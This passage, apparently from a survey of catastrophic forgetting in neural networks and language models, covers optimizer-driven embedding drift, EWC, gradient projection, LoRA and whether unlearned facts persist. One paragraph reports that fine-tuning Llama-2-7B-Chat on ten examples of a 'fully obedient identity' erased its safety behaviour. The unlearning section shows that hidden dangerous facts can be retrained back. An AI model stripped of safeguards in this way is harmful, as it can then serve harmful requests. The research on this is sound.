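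The weights that mattered most for forgetting were in the output embedding, the last layer's table with one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. Han and colleagues froze the weights in this table that typically had the smallest gradients. Most of these weights belong to tokens that are rare or absent in the new text. In five models, this removed 31 to 51% of the forgetting, and the models still learned Korean just as well. Freezing the same number of weights in the middle layers removed only 0.4 to 12.3%. A sixth model, with 160 million parameters, largely collapsed at the learning rate they had chosen, and freezing did not help until they lowered that rate.

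The softmax and Adam together cause this. The model scores a token by taking the dot product of that token's row with the signal from the layer below. If an English token never occurs in the Korean text, the model still gives it a small probability at every position, and the training step reduces that probability by pushing the token's row slightly away from the current signal. Positions where the token was the right answer would pull the row back, but the Korean text has none.

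Because these pushes keep the same sign, Adam moves the weights by nearly the full learning rate even though the gradients are small. Their median running size, √s in Adam's formula, was a hundred to a thousand times smaller in the output embedding than in the middle layers. Plain gradient descent would barely move these weights, but under Adam, thousands of rows that the new text never uses drift steadily in one direction.

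Input embeddings do not have this problem, because the rows for tokens absent from a batch get no gradient. In the five models with separate input and output tables, 35 to 51% of the input weights had never received a gradient by the end of training, while every output weight had received one. This supports the earlier estimate that many zero gradients in Qwen2.5-7B come from its input embedding.

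### A change to one constant

Adam adds a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, to √s before dividing by the sum. Han and colleagues raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embedding only. For a weight with √s of 5 × 10⁻⁸, this shrinks the step to about a two-thousandth of its former size. The rows for common tokens have larger gradients, so their steps shrink less.

| Model | Rise in loss, ordinary training | Rise in loss, larger ε | Forgetting removed |
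|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million | 0.664 | 0.373 | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4% |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 0.361 | 0.187 | 48.1% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.473 | 0.261 | 44.8% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 0.109 | 0.044 | 60.2% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3% |

The models learned Korean at least as well as before. The result for the smallest model in the table is less reliable, because the reduction ranged from 4.6% to 46.6% across six random seeds, and two of the runs also learned less Korean. Freezing the rows of all tokens that occurred fewer than 1,000 times worked about as well as raising ε, which supports the explanation that drift in these rows causes the damage.

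Han and colleagues tried to undo the drift after training by removing various amounts of the movement that the absent tokens' rows had in common, but this reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. The rest of the movement in these rows had adapted to the drift by the end of training, and removing that part instead increased forgetting by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4. By contrast, Sun and colleagues had greatly reduced priming by resetting a small share of weights after training on a single odd text.

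How much a model forgets depends on the new data. Han and colleagues measured the share of tokens in the old test text that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the share was 34% when the new data was math, 56% when it was code and 63% when it was Korean, and the loss on old text rose by 0.043, 0.080 and 0.657 respectively. In all three models tested, a higher share went with more forgetting. But the share does not predict the amount of forgetting, since it was only 7 percentage points higher for Korean than for code, while the rise in loss was about eight times as large.

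When the new data used familiar words, most of the forgetting occurred outside the output embedding. On Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers, freezing the output embedding removed less than 3% of the forgetting in the two Pythia models and 12% in Qwen, which uses the same table for input and output. Freezing the feed-forward layers removed 28 to 45%, but it also reduced learning by up to 15%. These middle layers hold both old and new knowledge, so protecting the old limits learning of the new. Even with Korean text, about half or more of the forgetting remained when the vulnerable output weights were frozen. The title's suggestion that forgetting "lives" in the output embeddings is therefore only partly right, and applies mainly to new data with a very different vocabulary.

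### Steep and flat starting points

The same weight changes can make one model forget more than another, because the loss on old material curves more sharply around the first model's weights. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether pretraining could produce models with less of this curvature.

Their main method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), computes two gradients at each step. It uses the first to move the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then computes the second gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This favors regions where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. The extra gradient roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

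Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20 to 150 million parameters, using either SAM or AdamW, and fine-tuned them on five datasets. The difference was clearest when they fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models to write code. Once both models performed equally well on code, loss on general text had risen by 0.5 for the model pretrained with AdamW and by 0.1 for the one pretrained with SAM. Before fine-tuning, the SAM models were no better than the AdamW models, and sometimes slightly worse. The SAM models still forgot less when compared with AdamW models that had the same pretraining loss.

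A higher learning rate during pretraining had a similar effect, probably because large steps overshoot and cannot settle where the loss curves steeply. Ending pretraining with a shorter period of falling learning rates also helped. In both cases, the settings that gave the best model before fine-tuning did not lead to the least forgetting.

To save computation, Watts and colleagues used SAM only for the last 50 billion tokens of training an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, after it had trained on 4 trillion tokens. Compared with the usual training, this reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of math problems, by 22% on another math dataset and by 35% on general instructions. It did not reduce forgetting on a music dataset. The model also lost 40% less performance when they rounded its weights to 4 bits. Rounding adds no new knowledge, so part of the model's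 vulnerability must come from its starting weights rather than from conflicts with what it learns later.

Measurements on the 60-million-parameter models support the explanation. SAM reduced the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning moved the weights. But the curvature formula usually overestimated the damage, and it became less accurate at higher fine-tuning learning rates. This may be one reason the importance-weighted distance in Shenfeld and colleagues' table, a similar measure, explained only 58% of the variation. Such measures also usually treat each weight separately, so they miss how changes to several weights combine. Watts and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether flatter starting points would also help with RL.

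### Do larger models forget less?

Many comparisons find less forgetting in larger models. In Harmon and colleagues' results, the s1.1 reasoning models lost 7.7% of their answers with 7 billion parameters, 5.3% with 14 billion and 3.9% with 32 billion. Smaller models guess more, and a correct guess before training can become a wrong one afterwards, but even fresh random guesses would explain less than a quarter of this difference. For instruction tuning, losses fell from 8.5% with 3 billion parameters to 6.7% with 32 billion, and guessing could explain about half of that drop. After further pretraining on code, losses were 6.8, 7.6, 8.0 and 6.4% from the smallest model to the largest, with no steady trend.

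Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, found that forgetting depends on the amount of new data as well as the size of the model. They fine-tuned models to translate between English and a few other languages, then tested language combinations that were not in the training data. Qwen forgot much less with 7 billion parameters than with 0.5 billion, and two smaller translation models showed a similar difference. Most models forgot little after training on 117,000 sentence pairs, but all of them forgot more after training on 54 million, and the translation models failed almost completely on some combinations. To rule out differences in data quality, they also trained models on samples of increasing size from the larger dataset. Forgetting was small with 12,000 sentences per language pair and severe with 1.2 million.

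The wording of the training examples could matter as much as model size. Fine-tuning the small Qwen model with instructions in ordinary language improved its English-to-Indonesian translations from 71.6 to 80.9 on a common quality score, although it had not trained on Indonesian. Fine-tuning it on the same sentences, but with short codes naming the languages, raised the score only to 72.1. Averaged over four combinations with Indonesian as the target, the score rose from 64.0 to 65.3 with instructions, which shows transfer, but fell to 60.9 with codes, which shows forgetting.

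Other results contradict the idea that size protects a model from forgetting. Luo and colleagues, cited by Harmon and colleagues, found that forgetting increased with size between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their supervised chemistry training with Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with better general skills, but none of the three reached high accuracy in chemistry without losing a substantial part of those skills.

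The studies may conflict partly because they hold different things constant. Training on a fixed amount of new data may change a large model less than a small one, so the large model forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues instead compared models at every stage on the way to high accuracy on the new task, however much the models had to change.

Han and colleagues' longer runs show that forgetting can keep growing as training continues. After 40 million tokens of Korean, their largest models seemed to have forgotten little. By 160 million tokens, the rise in loss on old text had grown from 0.238 to 0.305 in the model with 6.9 billion parameters, and from 0.044 to 0.076 in the one with 12 billion. The runs used different learning rates, so the two sizes can't be compared fairly. But in both models, a test at 40 million tokens would have missed a good part of the forgetting measured at 160 million.

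## Whether forgotten content is erased or only out of reach

When further training makes a model miss a question it used to answer correctly, the weights may no longer encode the association, or they may still encode it but the model fails to retrieve it. In the second case, a little training might restore the association, so someone who wants to remove private or dangerous information from a model needs that information to be erased.

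*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines a fact as completely removed when the model's weights share no information with it, so that no method could work out the fact from the weights. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If that date has been completely removed from a model, the final weights would not differ in any predictable way had the organization been founded in 1949 and the model learned that date instead.

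By this standard, the two-association memory that trained on B alone forgot A without erasing it. Training on B lowered its answer to A from 1 to 0.04, but changed the weights only along B's key. The part of A's key at right angles to B's key still contributes 0.64 to the answer, and the part along B's key now contributes −0.6. A memory that had learned only B would answer −0.6 to A. Both memories fail a test that accepts only answers near 1, but the error is 0.96 for the memory that once learned A and 1.6 for the one that never did. If each step of training on A halves the error, the first memory needs about 0.7 fewer steps to reach the same error.

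In larger networks, researchers cannot read off what remains so easily. They use three tests, for which the two possibilities predict different results:

| Test | If the association is erased | If it is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the forgotten items again | The model learns them no faster than similar new items | The model learns them faster |
| Train on other, unrelated old items | The forgotten items stay lost | The forgotten items may return |
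| Train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal signals | The probe does no better than on a network that never learned the items | The probe may still find the answers |

### Savings in small networks

Psychologists call faster relearning of forgotten material "savings", a measure dating to Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments of 1885. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, looked for savings in a copy of McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic network. After 40 passes through the ones facts and then 40 through the twos, the network got only 12.5% of the ones right. They then retrained it on the ones, mixed with new threes facts. Accuracy on the ones rose to 86.3% after three passes and 97.5% after five.

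This rapid recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network did about as well on the threes during those five passes. Only over the first 25 passes did it make significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. A control network learned both sets from the start with equal ease, so some trace of the ones had probably survived.

Savings can also grow with practice. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), a deep network was repeatedly retrained on old tasks, and the training it needed to regain the required accuracy fell roughly as a power law in the number of retrainings.

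Recovery of an old item without any practice on it is stronger evidence. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, taught a small network 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary patterns, then five new pairs, which damaged the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, the other 50 at first improved almost as much. This happened even when they retrained only ten. Because the pairings were random, the practiced pairs contained no information about the rest, so the improvement must have come largely from information still stored in the weights.

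The explanation is easiest to see in a network with one layer. Let g be the change that the new learning made to the weights. The resulting errors on two old inputs, a and b, are a·g and b·g. A training step on a then has this effect on b:

```
change in loss on b ≈ −η (a·g)(b·g)(a·b)
average over random g ≈ −η σ² (a·b)²
```

Here η is the learning rate and σ² is the variance of the changes in g. The average contains a square, so retraining on one old item tends to help the others and, on average, never harms them. This bias arises because the same displacement of the weights caused the errors on both items. Overlap between unrelated items usually has no such bias.

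Hinton and Plaut calculate that, when inputs are random zeros and ones, a small weight update to relearn one old item improves another old item about 25% as much as an update for that second item would. These gains add up, so when 50 old items are retrained together, each old item left out improves 94% as much as each retrained one, and with ten items the figure is 77%. These figures apply only to the start of retraining, and the benefit fades as it continues.

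### Spurious forgetting in language models

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) use "spurious forgetting" to describe when a model performs worse on a task but keeps the underlying knowledge. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 invented people, then on questions and answers about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

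To find out what remained, the researchers took copies of the model at different points, trained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and copies from the end of training on the new people scored 96%. Facts about one invented person do not reveal facts about another, so the model must have kept almost all of the biographies.

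The retraining used half of the old questions, which is still a very large set and may have been enough to teach question answering from scratch. The experiment therefore shows that the biographies survived, but it does not show that the skill of answering questions about them did. This fits Zheng and colleagues' proposed explanation that the model loses "task alignment", the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular task.

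Their measurements of the weights give some support to this idea. The first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same directions as the earlier question training had, apparently undoing it. Later steps moved the lower layers in nearly perpendicular directions, which the researchers argue shifts the internal signals without destroying their main structure. Their proof covers only a stack of linear layers and assumes that the updates are perpendicular to the existing weights.

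A second experiment did use little data. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity reduced its score on a safety test from 100% to zero. Training it further on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, for ten passes, raised the score to about 99%. But refusing is a simple behavior, and a model without safety training might also learn it from ten examples. Without that comparison, the result is weaker evidence than the biographies that forgotten content remains stored.

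### Forgetting that reverses without retraining

Sometimes the new training itself brings old facts back. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. They split the possible answers to each question, such as cities, in half, and drew A's answers from one half and B's from the other. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

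Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned them, even though A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both halves instead, recall of A and B declined slowly from the start. Unlike anticipatory recovery, the collapse and partial recovery of A do not depend on a repeating order of training data.

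Palit and colleagues separate two effects of the new training. A shift common to all the old facts of A hides them, while a slower drift, different for each fact, erodes them. The common shift arises because questions about different people have similar wording, so their keys overlap, and whatever the corrections for the new facts have in common carries over to every old fact. Here, the corrections all favor answers from B's half. An invented example shows the difference between the two effects for a person from Boston, with Boston and Denver in A's half of the answers and Lima and Oslo in B's.

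| Stage | Boston | Denver | Lima | Oslo | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Boston |
| After a common shift | 6 | 3 | 7 | 6 | Lima |
| After a common shift and drift | 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 | Lima |
| After drift, with the shift removed | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Denver |

After the shift, the model gives the same wrong answer with or without drift, but removing the shift restores Boston only if there was no drift. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in scores from the old facts in the trained transformer, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

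The recovery depends on the normalization layers. Because they keep each signal at a fixed size, a large common shift shrinks the part of the signal that identifies a particular fact. This helps the model with the new facts at first, because the parts that identify them still lead to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the right answers, the shift interferes with them, and training reduces it. In a simplified memory without normalization, the old facts never came back.

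The researchers then fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on new facts and tracked its recall of 422 facts it already knew. Recall of the old facts fell and then recovered when the new facts were about invented people with random employers and cities. When the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers, recall kept falling, even after the model had learned them all. The proposed reason is that the type of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and training never reverses it.

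Yet most of those old facts were still in the weights. Palit and colleagues restored most of them by removing the strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The model also lost some of the new facts after the edit, but it still recalled more old facts than an unedited model that recalled as many new ones. This evidence comes from one language model, and a similar repair of the output embedding by Han and colleagues largely failed.

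### Recovery after unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to remove particular content from a model, usually by further training. Deeb and Roger applied three methods to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. One raised the loss on the unwanted facts, another disturbed the model's internal signals when those facts came up, and the third trained it on wrong answers. They then retrained the model on 628 questions about the unwanted facts and tested it on 157 others, chosen so that learning the answers to the first set would not help with the second.

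For facts from pretraining, accuracy on the questions left out of the retraining returned to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. The questions were multiple choice, so lucky guesses raise this figure somewhat, but the recovery still means that the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than erasing them.

To check that the test could detect hidden facts, the researchers taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. Because the unlearning didn't change the first half, the birthdays had to still be present there. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the targeted birthdays from 98% to 35%. Retraining the model on some of these birthdays raised its accuracy on the rest to 83%.

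Ordinary unlearning of birthdays gave the opposite result. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the whole model on random birthdays and then unlearned them, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy for two of the three unlearning methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so almost nothing came back. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. The facts that survived in the biography experiments also came from pretraining, so conclusions from them may not extend to facts learned in a short fine-tuning run.

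If retraining a network on some of the forgotten facts does not recover the others, this does not prove that the others were erased, because the unlearning method may have hidden each fact in a different part of the network.

### What probes find

Probes test for lost content. A probe is trained on labeled examples of an old task while the network's weights stay fixed. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022), by Davari and colleagues, measures forgetting as the drop in a probe's accuracy on the old task after the network learns a new one.

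In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), several unlearning methods reduced an image classifier's accuracy on a class to zero, but a probe could still identify the class from the classifier's internal signals. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) found that when image networks were trained on new tasks, some information about the old task was lost and some was only hidden. A linear correction to the signals restored most of the probe's accuracy on the old task, but recovery was complete for only one of the training methods.

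Other probing experiments find that the content is gone. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeated an experiment by Hess and colleagues, in which an image network learned a series of tasks. Probe accuracy on one task rose when the network trained on it, then quickly fell back to its level before that training, when the probe could already classify some of the images.

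That earlier level is the right baseline because a probe can use general features, such as edges and textures, to sort images the network has never learned to classify. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) argues that forgetting is mostly a loss of access, but it acknowledges a warning from van de Ven and colleagues that a successful probe does not by itself show that knowledge of the task remains.

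Probes can also miss content that is still in the weights, because they read the signals a network produces for a given input, which may not reflect every stored fact. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on models unlearned with the signal-disturbing method, although carefully written prompts can still extract the information.

### Why fast relearning cannot settle the question

Relearning supplies the missing content again, so the model may be learning it anew. *What should we forget?* (2025) demonstrates this in a computer model of memory. The researchers deleted a third of the memory's entries, which reduced accuracy on them from about 95% to chance. When the evidence for the deleted entries kept recurring, the memory soon rewrote them and became identical to an undamaged copy, so its later performance did not show that anything had been deleted.

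A fair test compares the model with one that never learned the content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses this comparison for unlearning. Fine-tuning on separate, harmless data can bring back unlearned content, but it should not produce that content in a model retrained without it. Slow relearning alone can also mislead as evidence of erasure, because some methods deliberately slow fine-tuning without removing anything.

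Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, built such comparisons for single facts in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some copies learned an invented fact, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium. Control copies saw both names equally often, but never together. A third group learned a wrong element for Myrorak. After all copies had trained on about 3,000 other facts without rehearsal, Zhou measured how quickly each learned the right answer.

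Copies that had learned the fact before needed about 0.7 fewer steps than the controls. Facts the model had never seen took about 4 steps, so earlier learning saved roughly 18% of the steps. Copies with the wrong answer had no advantage over the controls, which suggests that practice with the question does not explain the savings. Most of the speed came from how easy such facts are to learn, so without the controls, a return to the right answer within a few steps would have looked like proof that the fact was intact.

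The number of relearning steps need not be proportional to how much of a fact is missing, so the 18% does not measure how much of the fact survived. The experiment also does not show where any trace is stored. The learned facts still had a small advantage in the model's output before relearning began, but the savings remained after Zhou adjusted for it.

The drop in output was a poor guide to these savings. Between steps 100 and 250 of the training on other facts, the learned facts' output advantage over the controls grew to about three times its lowest level, while the savings hardly changed. A lower test score therefore shows that the model fails on those questions when asked in that way, but it doesn't measure how much of the association the weights still hold. The failure is still a loss for users, who can't use a stored fact until something makes it accessible again.

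## Methods that limit which weights an update changes

If updates to shared weights cause forgetting, keeping new learning away from whatever the old answers depend on should prevent it. Each method below tests that idea. The test is fair only if the restricted model learns about as much as an unrestricted one, because a model can also avoid forgetting by not learning anything new.

### Penalties on important weights

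*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which lets every weight change but penalizes changes to important weights. Once a network has learned the old material, the gradient of the old loss is close to zero, so a weight change Δw increases that loss by about ½ Δwᵀ H Δw, where H is the Hessian (the curvature) of the old loss. EWC follows from this formula.

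H has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many to store. EWC keeps only the entries that pair a weight with itself. It estimates each one by the average squared gradient for that weight on the old data, known as the Fisher information, which equals the curvature near a minimum. Training on new data then uses this loss:

```
total loss = loss on new data + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²
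```

Here wᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ is the weight's importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, like a spring that is stiffer for more important weights.

Suppose a network has two weights, both zero, and the new task requires them to add up to 1. The new loss is half the squared error in their sum. The old loss is a hundred times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second, with F values of 10 and 0.1. The table shows where training ends with λ = 1. The equal penalty uses the average F value, 5.05, for both weights.

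| Penalty | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Sum | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Equal for both weights | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| EWC | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

Kirkpatrick's team found the same pattern in a network that learned to classify handwritten digits, then versions of the same digits with their pixels shuffled, each version using a different fixed order. With ordinary training, the network lost its ability to classify the earlier versions. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the first version better but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the new versions and could still classify the old ones.

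EWC can also penalize harmless changes, because it treats each weight separately. If the old answers depend only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves those answers unchanged, but EWC penalizes both changes.

### EWC on language models

Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on a million translations between Spanish and English. For EWC, they estimated each weight's importance from 10,000 general instructions and answers. The table shows translation quality, the average score on eight general tests, and how well the model followed instructions about the formality, grammatical gender or length of a translation.

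| Training | Translation quality | General tests | Translation instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| EWC | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| LoRA | 86.9 | 61.3 | 33.2 |
| KL penalty on the translation data | 86.9 | 57.8 | 32.1 |
| Extra examples of general and translation instructions | 87.0 | 60.6 | 67.0 |
| The same, with translation instructions worded differently from the test | 87.0 | 60.9 | 33.7 |

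Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) cut the loss of general ability from 11.0 points to 1.7 without reducing translation quality, which is good evidence that limiting changes to important weights can prevent damage. But it hardly protected the model's ability to follow instructions about how to translate. When the prompt asked for a formal translation, the model still addressed the listener informally. Using examples of these instructions to estimate which weights were important did not help either.

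Scholz and colleagues suggest that a penalty can hold the weights behind general skills in place because translation training requires little change to them. The instructions, however, apply to the same inputs the model is training on, so the weights behind the instructions receive a gradient throughout. This explanation is a hypothesis, because the researchers did not measure how far individual weights moved.

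Results from Yang and colleagues are consistent with this. Their old and new questions came from the same benchmarks, so both probably relied on many of the same weights. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, EWC reduced the share of forgotten answers from 19.8% to 8.5% on common-sense questions, but only from 21.4% to 20.3% on MMLU. On science questions, the share rose from 9.3% to 17.2% with EWC.

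EWC may also misjudge which weights matter. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, point out that the gradient nearly vanishes when a model is confident and right. If the right answer has a probability of 99%, the error signal for its score is −0.01, and its square is 0.0001. At 50%, the square is 0.25, or 2,500 times as large. The importance estimate should be lower for a confident answer, because the loss is flatter around it. But at 99%, the curvature with respect to that score is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099, so the squared gradient understates it about a hundredfold if the model is right every time.

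Liu and Chang therefore reverse the signs of the logits when calculating importance, which turns a confident right answer into a large error. This improved EWC on image classification and on models that process both images and text. But in preliminary tests on a smaller Llama model, Scholz and colleagues got better results from the original EWC.

### Removing the harmful part of a gradient

Gradient projection restricts the direction of an update instead of protecting particular weights. Suppose a network has two weights. The gradient of the old loss is a = (3, 4) and the gradient of the new loss is g = (2, −4). Their dot product is −10, so an ordinary step on the new material raises the old loss. Projection subtracts the part of g that lies along a:

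```
g − (g·a / a·a) a = (2, −4) + 0.4 × (3, 4) = (3.2, −2.4)
```

The result has a dot product of zero with a, so a small step leaves the old loss unchanged. Its dot product with g is 16, compared with 20 for g itself, so the new loss falls 80% as fast as it would without projection. Both weights still change, and the first changes more than it would have under g.

Versions of the method differ in what they remove from the new gradient. A-GEM compares the new gradient with the average gradient on a sample of old examples and projects the new one only if the two conflict. Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) stores many old gradients and removes every direction they span, even directions in which the new step would have helped with the old examples.

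Yang and colleagues tested both on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the table, "learned" is the share of previously wrong answers that became right, and "forgot" is the share of previously right answers that became wrong.

| Method | MMLU: learned | MMLU: forgot | Medical questions: learned | Medical questions: forgot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 21.4% | 27.1% | 46.5% |
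| OGD | 18.9% | 0.7% | 20.2% | 0.2% |
| A-GEM | 19.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.2% |
| Freezing conflicting weights | 24.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |

Projection reduced forgetting by more than 95%, although it does not limit how many weights change. The projected models also learned about a fifth to a quarter less, but that difference is too small to explain the drop in forgetting. This is strong evidence that forgetting comes from the part of the update that conflicts with old answers, not from the number of shared weights that change.

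The last row shows Yang's own method. At each step, it multiplies the old and new gradients weight by weight and freezes every weight whose product is negative. In the two-weight example, the products are 6 and −16, so it freezes the second weight and updates only the first. The new loss then falls 20% as fast as in an ordinary step, compared with 80% for projection. These single-step figures therefore do not explain why this method learned more than projection over the whole run.

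These methods could use the gradients of the same old questions later used to measure forgetting, an advantage a developer would rarely have. When only some of the old questions were available, freezing conflicting weights still reduced forgetting by 59 to 82% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

The guarantee also covers only small steps. If the old loss is at a minimum, its average gradient is zero, so there is no direction to remove, but a step can still raise the old loss because of its curvature. OGD avoids this problem by storing gradients of the network's outputs, which do not go to zero when the answers are right.

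### Low-rank adapters

In LoRA, the low-rank change to each frozen weight matrix W is the product of two thin trained matrices, B and A. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, write the layer's output for an input x as

```
output = (W + (α/r) B A) x
```

Here r is the rank and α is a scaling factor. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B and A together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many.

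The adapter nevertheless changes nearly every entry of the combined matrix. Suppose B is a column with the entries 1 and 2, and A is the row (3, −1, 2). Their product has the rows (3, −1, 2) and (6, −2, 4), so five trained numbers change all six entries. The low rank restricts how the adapter can change the layer's response to its input. The adapter's output depends only on the r numbers in Ax, so it adds nothing to the layer's output when they are all zero, as they are for the input (1, 1, −1).

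Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, because W never changes. But while the adapter is in use, it can interfere with old answers, as any other update can.

Comparisons at a single setting often favor LoRA. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026), full fine-tuning of an image-text model on satellite images reached 97.2% accuracy but kept 41.2% of the model's earlier accuracy on a test with everyday objects. LoRA reached 95.2% and kept 86.4%.

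The learning rate complicates such comparisons. According to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), models with the same loss on the new data forget more if they reached that loss with a higher learning rate. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, therefore tried a range of learning rates for each method and also tested the models partway through training. For every LoRA version of GPT-2, they found a fully fine-tuned version that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning also gave a better balance between learning and forgetting for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on math, when it used the same optimizer as pretraining.

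This agrees with Marek and colleagues, whose LoRA model learned less and forgot more than an ordinary one. It does not explain the image-text result, where full fine-tuning kept at most 55% of the earlier accuracy even at the lowest learning rate tested. Whether LoRA helps seems to depend on the model and the task.

A method can also protect a model's performance on some earlier tasks better than on others. In *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a robot-control model on a new task until it succeeded 90% of the time. The table shows the model's success rates on two groups of earlier tasks.

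| Training | "Object" tasks | "Goal" tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58% | 40% |
| Full fine-tuning | 2% | 16% |
| LoRA | 10% | 38% |

LoRA preserved one group almost completely and lost most of the other. One would expect this if the adapter's few directions matter for some old skills but not others.

### Why adapters can fail over several tasks

Shuttleworth and colleagues found signs of this interference in the weights. Every weight matrix has some directions along which it acts most strongly. LoRA often adds what they call intruder dimensions, which are strong new directions nearly at right angles to each of the original ones. Full fine-tuning almost never adds them. When the researchers weakened the intruder dimensions after training, the model became much better at predicting general text and lost little of the new skill. Their LoRA models usually forgot less than fully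 fine-tuned ones after a single task, but more after a series of tasks, during which intruder dimensions accumulated.

*Merge before Forget* (2025) also reports severe forgetting when a single adapter learns one task after another. But *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the method reduces forgetting over a series of tasks, and links this to the frozen original weights. The results may not conflict, because that experiment used encoders, which turn text into internal vectors instead of generating new text.

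A higher rank lets the adapter learn in more directions, but also gives it more ways to interfere with what the network already learned. In *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026) calculated both effects for a simple network that learns two tasks. Raising the rank improved learning of the second task until the adapter could represent all the features that task needed. Beyond that point, higher ranks only increased forgetting of the first task. Liu, Wang and Zhang found that larger ranks generally gave a better balance between learning and forgetting. Both findings can be true because Liu, Wang and Zhang compared the ranks using the best learning rate and stopping point for each.

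A low-rank update can still change the network in directions that cause forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a curvature-based penalty, similar to EWC, on the adapter's weights. This reduced forgetting while the model still learned well.

### Sparse memory layers

A memory layer is a large table of slots, each with its own key and value. For each token, the layer finds the few keys that best match its input and adds up their values, weighted by how well each key matches. This is similar to how a mixture-of-experts layer selects experts, but with up to millions of tiny experts. Each token uses only a few slots, so an update can leave most of them unchanged.

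Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a memory of one million slots replaced one feed-forward layer. They froze the rest of the model, but updating every slot that a batch used still caused considerable forgetting. Some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, so almost every text needs them. The researchers therefore gave each slot a score:

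```
score = (slot's share of reads in this batch) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))
```

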